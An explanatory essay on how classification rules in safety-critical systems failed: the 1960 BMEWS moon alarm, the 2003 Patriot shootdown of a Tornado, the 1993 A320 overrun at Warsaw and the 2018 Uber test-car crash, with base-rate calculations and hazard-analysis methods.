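In October 1960 the US Air Force had just begun operating the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), near Thule in Greenland. The system was meant to give at least 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, Ray's official history for the Air Defense Command, describes four radar antennas at Thule, each about 50 metres high and 120 metres wide. They sent out two flat beams, or fans, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan, then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path from its distance, direction and speed. The results went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs.

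On 5 October the moon rose in front of the antennas. NORAD received a report that something had crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. The alarm went to level five, the highest at the time. The slow crossing was a clue that the object was not a missile, because planners expected a missile's entire flight to last only 33 to 46 minutes.

A radar measures distance by timing echoes. Ray gives these radars an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, or about 4,600 kilometres. An echo from that distance returns in 0.03 seconds, while an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, and unless something marks which pulse an echo belongs to, the equipment will time it from the latest one. If pulses went out every 0.04 seconds (an invented figure), an echo that returned after 2.57 seconds would arrive 0.01 seconds after the latest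 pulse, and the moon would appear to be 1,500 kilometres away. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, the moon's echoes looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles.

Timing echoes in this way depends on the domain assumption that any echo strong enough to detect comes from something within range. This assumption is safe for a weak radar. Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, explain that the Thule radar could detect the moon because it had great power and a large antenna. The assumption failed because the radar was so good. Time's writer remarked that the equipment had met every specification.

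BMEWS's planners had considered false matches. The Air Force's November 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that designed much of the radar, studied how meteors and the aurora affected the false-alarm rate. It also did pioneering work on detecting the moon and planets with its experimental radar at Millstone Hill. Someone close to the project could therefore probably have added the moon to the list of false-alarm sources if asked to review it.

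McManus (1996), a technician who later worked at Thule, explains the alarm differently in his memoir *BMEWS*. He says that the echoes' angles and speeds did not fit the criteria for a threat, but that there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer. If so, the computer's limited capacity was at least partly to blame. His account is second-hand, and he places NORAD's command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, while Ray places it at Ent Air Force Base. But he may be partly right, because the computer never predicted where any missile would land. The moon evidently satisfied the rule for raising an alarm but not the rule for calculating an impact point.

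### Why people doubted the alarm

Smith relied on Edmund Berkeley's book *The Computer Revolution*, which cited newspaper reports from December 1960. The official histories confirm the main facts. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the same date as Ray and also attributes the alarm to the moon. Stone and Banner date the alarm to 6 September, but they also place it in the station's first phase of operation, which began at the end of that month, so October is more likely.

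Smith is less reliable on why nobody launched a counter-attack. He says people doubted the alarm because the system was new, international tension was not especially high and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Ray, like Wainstein and colleagues, says instead that NORAD treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed. That evidence also came from the warning system, but from a different part of its calculations.

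Stone and Banner add that NORAD had to confirm an alarm by telephone with the radar site before alerting the president or the bombers. An Air Force captain at Thule asked for time to check the radar. He switched off the transmitter in the sector that was producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop and concluded that they came from the moon. This test could rule out a fault in the receiver, but it could not have identified the moon on its own, because echoes from real missiles would also have stopped. He would also have had to notice that the echoes continued for 2.6 seconds after the switch-off, or find out where the moon was.

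The story about Khrushchev was in print by the following year. An article in Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, says that Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge of NORAD that day, asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Neither official history mentions the question, but both cover the episode in only a few sentences, so Slemon may well have asked it. However, there is no good evidence that the answer decided the matter.

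Khrushchev's whereabouts would have been useful to know because that information did not come from the radar. It could not explain the echoes, but it made a Soviet attack less likely to begin with. Such facts can also mislead. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, warns that people might read the same ambiguous data differently when tension is high. He also repeats a popular claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, a figure that appears in neither official history.

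Wright notes that accounts differ on whether the staff stayed calm or came close to panic. Time describes a "frantic flap", with bombers waiting on runways, while Ray reports no such scene. As an official historian, Ray had some reason to play down the confusion, though Time also had some reason to play it up. Smith also says that an attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable. Ray lists broken cables among the system's early problems but blames fishing trawlers.

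The contractor, the Radio Corporation of America, proposed the first repair, a test that removed most of the moon alarms. A member of a Lincoln Laboratory team then suggested changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. A missile's echo returns almost at once, on the frequency in use, but the moon's echo returns after the change, so the receiver ignores it. The team presented this idea to NORAD's commander in January 1961, and the frequency changes ended the remaining moon alarms.

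Interference from maintenance equipment and from vehicles near the antennas caused later false alarms, but it affected only one fan at a time. Satellites and their fragments crossed both fans, as a missile would, and caused false alarms until engineers installed another modification in July 1961. The Air Force already knew about satellites when it ordered BMEWS, within weeks of the first satellite's launch. In each case the engineers excluded a kind of false match only after it had caused alarms.

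### A Tornado on its way home

Late on 22 March 2003, Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

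The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were "very broad". ZG710 met them as it started to descend. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It did not suggest that the computer had misapplied them, so testing the computer against its specification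 would probably have found nothing wrong.

The criteria were one of eight contributory factors, which the Board did not rank.

| Factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from all over the world |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft classified as a missile |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little training on Iraqi threats or false alarms |
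| Autonomous operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routing and airspace control | The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |
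| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without IFF |

Several of these factors affected whether the aircraft counted as a missile. A rule that treats the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile depends on friendly aircraft replying. The battery could interrogate in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and the Board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the firing. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The Board thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure. Some of these failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for an aircraft with failed IFF.

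The effect of the missing Mode 1 codes is harder to assess. The Board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, but if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the battery would have received no Mode 1 reply even with the codes loaded.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had little other information because they could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. NORAD's staff in 1960 had a direct line to the radar site and enough time for someone to question the alarm.

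In April 2003 a Patriot battery also misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down, killing the pilot. When many friendly aircraft fly within view of many batteries, even a very improbable error can lead to deaths.

### How often a match is a missile

The proportion of missiles among everything a radar tracks is their base rate. When it is low, most matches can be false even if the criteria seem accurate. Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is a missile, that 99% of missiles match the criteria, and that 1% of all other tracks match too. These figures are invented, and so are the others in the calculations that follow. Bayes' rule, which combines a base rate with the strength of new evidence, gives the probability that a matching track is a missile:

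P(missile | match) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

The same result is easier to see by counting. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are missiles and 99 of those match. Of the 99,900 other tracks, 999 match. That makes 1,098 matches, of which only 99, or about 9%, are missiles.

If 1 track in 10 is a missile, a track that matches the same criteria has about a 92% probability of being one. A crew could therefore reasonably trust a match under heavy missile attack but be badly wrong to trust it in a sky full of friendly aircraft, although the computer is the same in both cases. Khrushchev's presence in New York would lower the base rate, because it made a missile less likely before anyone considered the echoes.

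To find the 1%, someone has to measure how often harmless objects meet the criteria where the system will operate, because the figure cannot be derived from the specification. In Kuwait, the Army could have run Patriot's classification program on returning aircraft with the launchers disabled, and used flight plans and onboard recorders to establish what each track was. Those records did not depend on Patriot's criteria, so they would have provided an independent check. Some of the aircraft would have needed to switch off their transponders, because otherwise the trial would have tested the criteria only when IFF worked.

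Such a trial might well have revealed the danger. ZG710 was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem, so other aircraft were presumably making similar descents. But the battery would have had to be in the right position during the trial, because an aircraft looks more like an anti-radiation missile when it is heading towards the radar. At Thule, a month of operation with the alarms disconnected from NORAD would have been long enough to include radar echoes from the moon.

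A trial with no false matches can still leave considerable doubt. If the true false-match rate is 0.3%, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent harmless tracks. Yet if 1 track in 1,000 is a missile and 99% of missiles are matched, that rate would make about three-quarters of all matches false. A trial also covers only the objects present at the time, so one held in 1957 would have included hardly any satellites.

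### What narrower criteria would cost

The Board preferred tighter criteria, based on the known threat. If Iraq had possessed a missile that intelligence officers did not know about, those criteria might have missed it, and the Patriot crew could have died. Measuring this risk requires data on real missiles, or good imitations of them, including types that the enemy may have acquired in secret. Flights by friendly aircraft do not provide that data.

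Suppose that narrower criteria match 90% of missiles and 0.1% of other tracks. For 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are missiles, the results are:

| | Broad criteria | Narrower criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles that match | 99 | 90 |
| Missiles missed | 1 | 10 |
| Other tracks that match | 999 | About 100 |
| Share of matches that are missiles | 9% | 47% |

The narrower criteria avoid about 900 false matches but miss nine more missiles, or about 100 false matches avoided for each extra missile missed. If the crew fire at every match, the change is worthwhile as long as missing a missile does less than 100 times the harm of firing at something harmless. If 1 track in 10 is a missile, however, the narrower criteria avoid only about 0.9 false matches for each extra missile missed, and the broad criteria may well be better. People can measure these rates, but they also have to decide how much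 worse one error is than the other.

The harm also depends on what people do after a match. At Thule a match led to a telephone call, so the broad criteria did no lasting damage, but in Kuwait it led to a launch. An army can keep broad criteria for warning a crew and require more evidence before the crew fires, such as confirmation from another radar or from headquarters. However, a real anti-radiation missile may leave the crew only about a minute, and each check uses up part of it.

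## How an Airbus decided that it had landed: Warsaw 1993

Patriot's criteria for a missile were broad enough to include a friendly aircraft. The Airbus A320's rule for "landed" had the opposite fault. It was too narrow and excluded an aircraft already rolling along the runway. On 14 September 1993, this rule delayed the braking of Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank, and two of the 70 people on board died.

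### Nine seconds between the wheels

The flight from Frankfurt arrived as a storm front was crossing the airport. The control tower warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that pilots often respond by flying faster, to keep speed in reserve. The crew added 20 knots, the most that Lufthansa's manual allowed.

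The aircraft crossed the start of the runway with a tailwind of about 15 knots, above the permitted 10. The tower had reported a wind that implied a headwind of about 10 knots, but the wind had turned. The aircraft's ground speed was 172 knots, or about 320 kilometres an hour. The pilot had lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind, so the right main wheels touched first.

| Seconds after first touch | Metres from start of runway | Event |
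|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear touches |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | Reverse thrust levers fully back |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main gear touches |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 13 | About 1,830 | Wheel brakes start to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reverse thrust at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at about 72 knots |

The pilots tried the wheel brakes immediately after the first touch, but the brakes did not work. The pilots probably thought that both main legs were down. The flight recorder logged the left leg's touchdown when a switch registered that the leg had compressed, so the left wheels may have brushed the runway a little earlier. Like the traffic light's log, this part of the record depends on the same sensor as the rule being examined.

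### What counted as landed

An A320 has three means of stopping. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine exhaust forwards. The wheels also have brakes. At the time of the accident, each device had its own conditions:

- The ground spoilers, once selected, extended if both main legs were compressed, or if the wheels on both main legs were turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots.
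- The thrust reversers, once selected, opened only if both main legs were compressed.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, worked once the wheels on both main legs were turning at more than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

Compressing one leg took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The crew had no way to override the conditions for spoilers and reversers. The truth table for those two devices has four rows:

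| Both legs compressed? | Both sets of wheels above 72 knots? | Spoilers can extend? | Reversers can open? | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | **The nine seconds after first touch** |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Did not occur |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | When the left leg compressed |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some seconds later, once the wheels had spun up |

Every device behaved as these conditions required. A test of the computers against the table would have passed, including in the first row.

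Clive Leyman, an engineer who had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, worked out why the legs did not compress. His *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) estimates that at 149 knots, the airspeed when the nose wheel touched, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes. The aircraft weighed about 58.8 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both legs takes 12.6 tonnes, or 6.3 tonnes each. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have had to slow to about 143 knots before both legs compressed, a delay Leyman estimates at about four seconds.

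The spoilers would have removed that lift and pressed the wheels down, but they could not extend until the wheels were pressed down. An aircraft that lands faster needs the spoilers more but has to wait longer for them. The alternative condition, wheel speed, did not help either, because the left wheels carried too little weight to spin up, if they were touching at all, and the right wheels were aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water without turning properly). High speed and a flooded runway could thus prevent both conditions from being met.

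The domain assumption was that an aircraft on the runway either presses on both landing gear legs or turns the wheels on both. Leyman calculates that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa allowed up to 20 extra knots, which left a margin of 3 knots, and he considers that too small in gusting wind. Airbus's manual allowed up to 15, which left a margin of 8. Flight 2904 was 29 knots above the normal approach speed at the start of the runway.

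Leyman describes the figure of 6,300 kilograms as the force needed to overcome friction in a rather stiff landing gear leg, so what counted as "landed" depended partly on how easily the leg moved. Ladkin reports the software researcher Peter Mellor's view that a software bug is just a design fault that happens to be in software, because designers can divide the same function between program and hardware in different ways. At Warsaw, a leg that moved more easily or a different line of code would have changed what counted as landed.

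### Why the rule was narrow

Spoilers and reversers can destroy an aircraft in flight. In May 1991 a reverser opened on one engine of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok. The aircraft went out of control and broke up, killing all 223 people on board. The accident shows what could happen if a system wrongly classified a flying aircraft as landed, although that was not the cause here. A designer who knew of it would have good reason to require evidence of landing from both legs.

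In later incidents, the rules classified an aircraft as being on the ground too easily. FlightGlobal reports that when a Lufthansa A320 tried to land at Hamburg in a strong crosswind in 2008, its left main gear touched briefly and the flight controls switched to "ground" mode, although the right gear had not touched and the aircraft was still technically airborne. Contact on one leg was enough to change the control mode, though it had not been enough to activate the spoilers and reversers at Warsaw. The switch halved the available movement of the ailerons, which control roll, and a wing struck the runway. German investigators found that the partial loss of control had contributed.

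Spoilers can also be dangerous if they extend during take-off, when the wheels are turning fast and the legs are compressed. The Swiss safety investigation board, the STSB, warned that the spoilers could extend automatically on an Airbus A220 taking off with too little thrust. In 2020 Canada's regulator agreed and required the manufacturer to plan a correction. The aircraft is on the ground in such a case, so detecting that perfectly would not remove the danger. The decision to extend the spoilers should depend on whether the crew want to stop and whether the aircraft can safely lose its lift. The position of the thrust levers is some evidence of the crew's intention, which is why the A320's spoilers also depended on it.

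### How much the delay mattered

Leyman modelled the landing from the recorded data and his own estimates of the aircraft's aerodynamics. In his model, the aircraft slowed to 70 knots in 2,828 metres, and the real aircraft took 2,830. He then changed one factor at a time and calculated how far from the start of the 2,800-metre runway the aircraft would have stopped.

| Single change | Stopping distance (m) | Saving (m) |
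|---|---|---|
| None | 3,160 | – |
| Airspeed only 20 knots above normal | 2,700 | 460 |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes | 2,745 | 415 |
| No aquaplaning | 2,910 | 250 |
| Tailwind of 10 knots | 2,955 | 205 |
| No long float before touchdown | 3,035 | 125 |
| Correct height on approach | 3,055 | 105 |

His table gives 3,610 as the starting point for these single changes, but the other figures make sense only if this is an error for 3,160. The savings cannot be added together because the factors overlap. For example, the high airspeed caused part of the delay.

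The delay lengthened the landing roll by less than the 755 metres between the two touches, because the aircraft would have needed some of that distance to slow down anyway. The distance needed to slow from v₁ to v₂ at a steady deceleration a is d = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a, which allows a rough check. The aircraft's ground speed fell from 87.5 to 79.2 metres per second between the touches, and it later slowed at about 2.1 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate would have taken about 330 metres, so the delay added about 425. If the delay is counted only from when the nose wheel touched, the same method gives about 300 metres. Leyman's figure of 415 is for a trigger of one main leg plus the nose leg, so it may be somewhat high, but it is the right order of magnitude.

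Leyman says that different braking logic would have shortened the distance to 2,510 metres, but that figure comes from a column of his table that also removes the aquaplaning. The fairer figure for changing the logic alone is 2,745 metres, 55 metres short of the runway's end. Leyman calls some of his inputs "guesstimated", so the aircraft might still have overrun, though much more slowly.

*An Example of Why-Because Analysis* counts an event as a necessary causal factor if the outcome would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. By Leyman's estimates, both the delay and the airspeed above the manual's limit pass this test. In its list of causes, the paper labels the conditions on leg compression and wheel speed as matters of design.

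The Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and said that the aircraft's design had also affected the outcome. The pilots had a display showing the tailwind and could have abandoned the landing. Leyman also criticises them, but he thinks there is little use in looking for a single cause. His calculations support this view, since they attribute 460 metres to the pilots' airspeed and 415 metres to the delay caused by the software.

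Leyman also claims that without aquaplaning, the spoilers would have extended promptly and the aircraft would have stopped in about 2,350 metres. This claim depends on his description of the rule, which differs from the investigators'. He says that one main leg on the ground was enough if the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. The investigators' description required that speed on both legs, in which case a dry runway would not have helped while the left wheels were off the ground.

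### What formal analysis found in the manual

In *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (1995), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin treated the pilots' manual as a specification and analysed it logically with predicate-action diagrams, a notation invented by Leslie Lamport. Each box in a diagram represents a state, such as "spoilers armed and retracted", and each arrow represents an action that changes it. To complete a diagram, the analyst lists every condition in the text, gives each one a value in every state, draws arrows both ways between every pair of states, and labels the arrows from the text. The analyst then deletes the arrows for changes that cannot happen. Any remaining arrow without a label marks a gap in the manual.

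Ladkin found several kinds of fault:

- **Actions confused with states.** Spoilers retract when the lever "is pushed down". If this describes the lever's position, then extended spoilers with the lever down indicate a fault. If it describes a movement, the pilot may only need to move the lever up and down again.
- **Missing connectives.** A list of ways to disarm the automatic brakes has "or" after some items and nothing after others, so a reader cannot be sure whether any one item is enough.
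- **Missing changes of state.** The manual explains how the brakes switch to their backup hydraulic supply but not how they switch back. It also omits how to disarm the spoilers and how to close the reversers.
- **A missing mode.** The manual lists four braking modes, but Ladkin's completed diagrams have five, because anti-skid stops working below 20 knots.

He also found a mathematical error. The anti-skid system needs the aircraft's current speed, which the manual calculates as v₀ − a·t, where v₀ is the wheel speed at touchdown, a is the present deceleration and t is the time since touchdown. This is correct only if the deceleration has been constant. If an aircraft hardly slows for nine seconds and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared for one second, it has lost 2.5 metres a second, but the formula gives a loss of 25. The correct expression adds up the deceleration over time:

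v = v₀ − ∫ a dt

Ladkin had no reason to think that the real system used the cruder formula. The manual described the system incorrectly, which is different from an error in the aircraft.

Ladkin could not find the missing answers in the diagrams. He guessed some of them from how aircraft usually work and left question marks on two arrows. An A320 captain told him what happens when a pilot presses two automatic-brake buttons at once.

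The manual gives the spoilers' landing condition only as "At MLG touch down", where MLG means main landing gear. It doesn't specify whether one leg or both must touch, or how hard. In Jackson's terms, it gives no designation for "touch down". Ladkin copies the phrase into an arrow label in his diagram, which would be the same whether a leg needed 600 or 60,000 kilograms to compress. Someone has to find out from real landings how much weight the wheels carry.

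Ladkin's method does show where to ask that question. He recommends listing every variable that represents something outside the computer and adding the word "sensed" to its name, so that "touchdown" becomes "sensed touchdown". A shorter version, *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, gives the Warsaw landing as an example of a sensed value that differed from the real one. Once a specification has separate names for the two, an engineer can ask when they might differ.

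More recent tools automate part of this search. Hall (2021) describes software that works backwards from a property of an avionics system to the assumptions under which the property holds. The software can also find gaps in requirements by using facts about the system's context, such as that a processor may malfunction and restart. But a tool could not have flagged the 72-knot condition because of aquaplaning unless someone had given it the fact that tyres aquaplane.

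### Asking when "no spoilers" is dangerous

Nancy Leveson, who attributes nearly all software accidents to unsafe requirements, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The method begins with the accidents people want to prevent. It treats safety as a control problem and looks for situations in which a command is dangerous even though every component works. It has four steps, applied here to the A320's spoilers.

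The analysts first name the losses, such as deaths and damage to the aircraft, and the hazards that can lead to them. The two hazards relevant here are an aircraft that cannot stop on the runway and an aircraft that loses lift when it needs to fly.

They then draw the control structure, in which the pilots arm the spoilers and set the thrust levers, the computers command the spoilers, and switches on the legs and sensors on the wheels send information back. The drawing would show that the pilots cannot extend the ground spoilers if the computers wrongly treat the aircraft as flying.

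Next they take each command and ask how it could be dangerous. STPA provides four standard forms of the question:

| "Extend the ground spoilers" | Dangerous situation |
|---|---|
| Not given | The aircraft is on the runway and the crew need to stop |
| Given | The aircraft is flying, or is taking off |
| Given too early or too late | Before the wheels are safely down, or nine seconds after touchdown |
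| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The spoilers retract while the aircraft is still fast, or stay out when the crew decide to go round again |

Finally, the analysts look for ways each situation could arise. "Not given" could result from a broken switch, but it could also happen with working switches if the wings carry most of the weight, the pilot holds one wing low and water stops the wheels from turning. The analysts can then write a new requirement, such as that spoilers must extend within two seconds (an invented figure) of touchdown at any speed and on any wet runway that the manual allows. Engineers can compare the existing conditions with that requirement, and Leyman's figures for lift suggest that the conditions would sometimes fail to meet it.

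In STPA, analysts judge the system's behaviour against hazards, so they can question a category that verification takes for granted. However, the table is easy to fill in after the accident. An analyst in 1985 who thought of landings as level, firm and at the correct speed might have written "a switch may be broken" and stopped there. The table prompts analysts to ask when withholding the spoilers is dangerous, but their answer depends on what they know about crosswinds, tyres and pilots. The analysis should therefore include both a landing-gear engineer and a pilot who has landed in storms.

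Evidence on how much STPA finds is mixed. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and John Thomas say that in comparisons it found everything that older methods found and more, including causes that involved no broken component, but they have an interest in the method. In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and three co-authors reported that STPA gave similar results to failure mode and effect analysis, in which analysts consider how each component might fail. They had applied both methods to a collision avoidance system for cars. A comparison on one system cannot settle the question, particularly because the analysts' skill may matter more than the method.

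STPA also does not determine how to balance the dangers it finds. Engineers face the same trade-off as with Patriot's criteria. To settle it, they need to know how often aircraft land lightly on one leg and how often a sensor wrongly reports a compressed leg in flight.

### What changed after the accident

The Polish investigators recommended that Lufthansa's manual tell pilots how much extra runway they need when they approach at a higher speed. The manual gave corrections for much less important factors, such as ice on the aircraft, but not for approach speed.

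Leyman learned of two other changes from informal contacts. Lufthansa temporarily advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, which would make an aircraft less likely to float along the runway. Airbus introduced new logic that removes part of the lift immediately on touchdown and leaves enough for the crew to abandon the landing safely.

The change to the logic deals sensibly with an uncertain category. A small reduction in lift puts more weight on the wheels, which helps compress the legs and so meet the conditions for full spoilers and reverse thrust. If the aircraft has only bounced, it can still fly. Airbus could therefore accept weaker evidence of a landing for the partial response than for the full one.

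## The pedestrian categories of Uber's test car: Tempe 2018

The Airbus computers only had to decide whether the aircraft had landed, but a self-driving car has to classify everything around it and predict where each thing will go next. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber misclassified a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road, failed to predict her path correctly, and killed her.

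Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the system's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system did moment by moment.

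### From detection to impact

The car was travelling in the right-hand of two through lanes at about 44 miles an hour, just below the speed limit. The woman was crossing from the central reservation on the car's left, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was just over 100 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
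|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
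| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | – | Impact at about 39 miles an hour |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its actions at each step followed from its design.

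### How a label became a predicted path

The system had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and other. It predicted an object's path by combining the places where it had already detected the object (its tracking history) with a typical goal for objects of that kind. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along the lane, and a bicycle there could have the same goal.

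The system assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", because it could not tell where an unknown object was likely to be heading. It treated these objects as static, and as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. This is reasonable for a cardboard box, but a person labelled "other" may keep walking.

Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it labelled the woman a vehicle and, with no earlier positions to use, predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, it had kept that label long enough to build a short tracking history. It then assigned her the goal of a vehicle in the left-hand lane and predicted that she would travel along that lane, beside the car. A moment later the label changed again, and the system stopped using that history too.

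Her earlier positions were enough to predict the collision, whatever label the system gave her. She was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation when the radar detected her, and 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left through lane. To judge by the widths of the road and its lanes, that lane began about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was crossing at roughly 1.7 metres a second. In the 3.9 seconds left before the collision she would cover nearly 7 metres more, reaching a point about 13 metres from the kerb. The car's lane extended from about 10 metres to 14. These positions are approximate, but a straight line through them leads into the car's lane at the time of the collision.

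Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, pointed out that this design could not support a rule to avoid anything on a collision course, whatever it was. He was working from press coverage shortly before the NTSB published its report. He thought a decent hazard identification exercise, in which engineers list possible dangers before testing, would have exposed both this fault and the poor choice of categories. He was judging after the event, but he is probably right, because pedestrians were already well known as vulnerable road users.

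The car's system had a pedestrian label, but it assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It might still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, based on her observed speed and direction, if it detected her continuously and labelled her a pedestrian throughout. Accounts of the crash are therefore not quite accurate when they say, as they often do, that the car had no category for jaywalkers, people who cross away from a crosswalk. In one passage the NTSB attributes the system's failure to label the woman a pedestrian to her distance from a crosswalk. Elsewhere it describes only the missing goal, and it does not explain how her location could have affected the label.

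Adding crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians would not alone have helped the victim, because the system classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". After the crash, Uber added that goal and also made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. But the engineers knew exactly what had happened when they changed the software, so the simulation is evidence only that they had fixed this fault.

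### An emergency that postponed braking

The system's response at 1.2 seconds depended on another category, "emergency". Uber defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a rate of change in deceleration of more than 5 metres per second cubed. At the second limit, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 metres per second squared.

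In an emergency the system suppressed braking for one second. It used the time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over, although the system gave her no alert at this stage. What followed depended on the situation at the end of the second:

- If braking within both limits could prevent the collision, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If it could not, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe.

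Uber introduced the delay because it was worried about false alarms. A car that brakes sharply for no visible reason is likely to be hit from behind, as Ladkin also observed. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression might be reasonable in a system under development, but criticised the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

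The definition of an emergency also made a successful stop unlikely. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres a second and had about 22 metres left, judging by its recorded speeds. By the braking formula used for the Warsaw landing, the car needed to decelerate at about 8.4 metres per second squared to stop in time. This was above Uber's limit but within the 9.0 that the local police calculated for this car on that road. After another second at the same speed, it would have had about 3 metres left and needed more than 60. A situation that requires too much braking at the start of that second requires even more by the end of it, unless the obstacle moves or turns out not to be there.

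The suppression itself had a fairly small effect on the impact speed. By a rough calculation, braking at 1.2 seconds within the system's own limits would have reduced it only from 39 miles an hour to about 35, because the braking would have built up slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and raised the second limit from 5 to 20. With both changes and the same maximum deceleration, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour.

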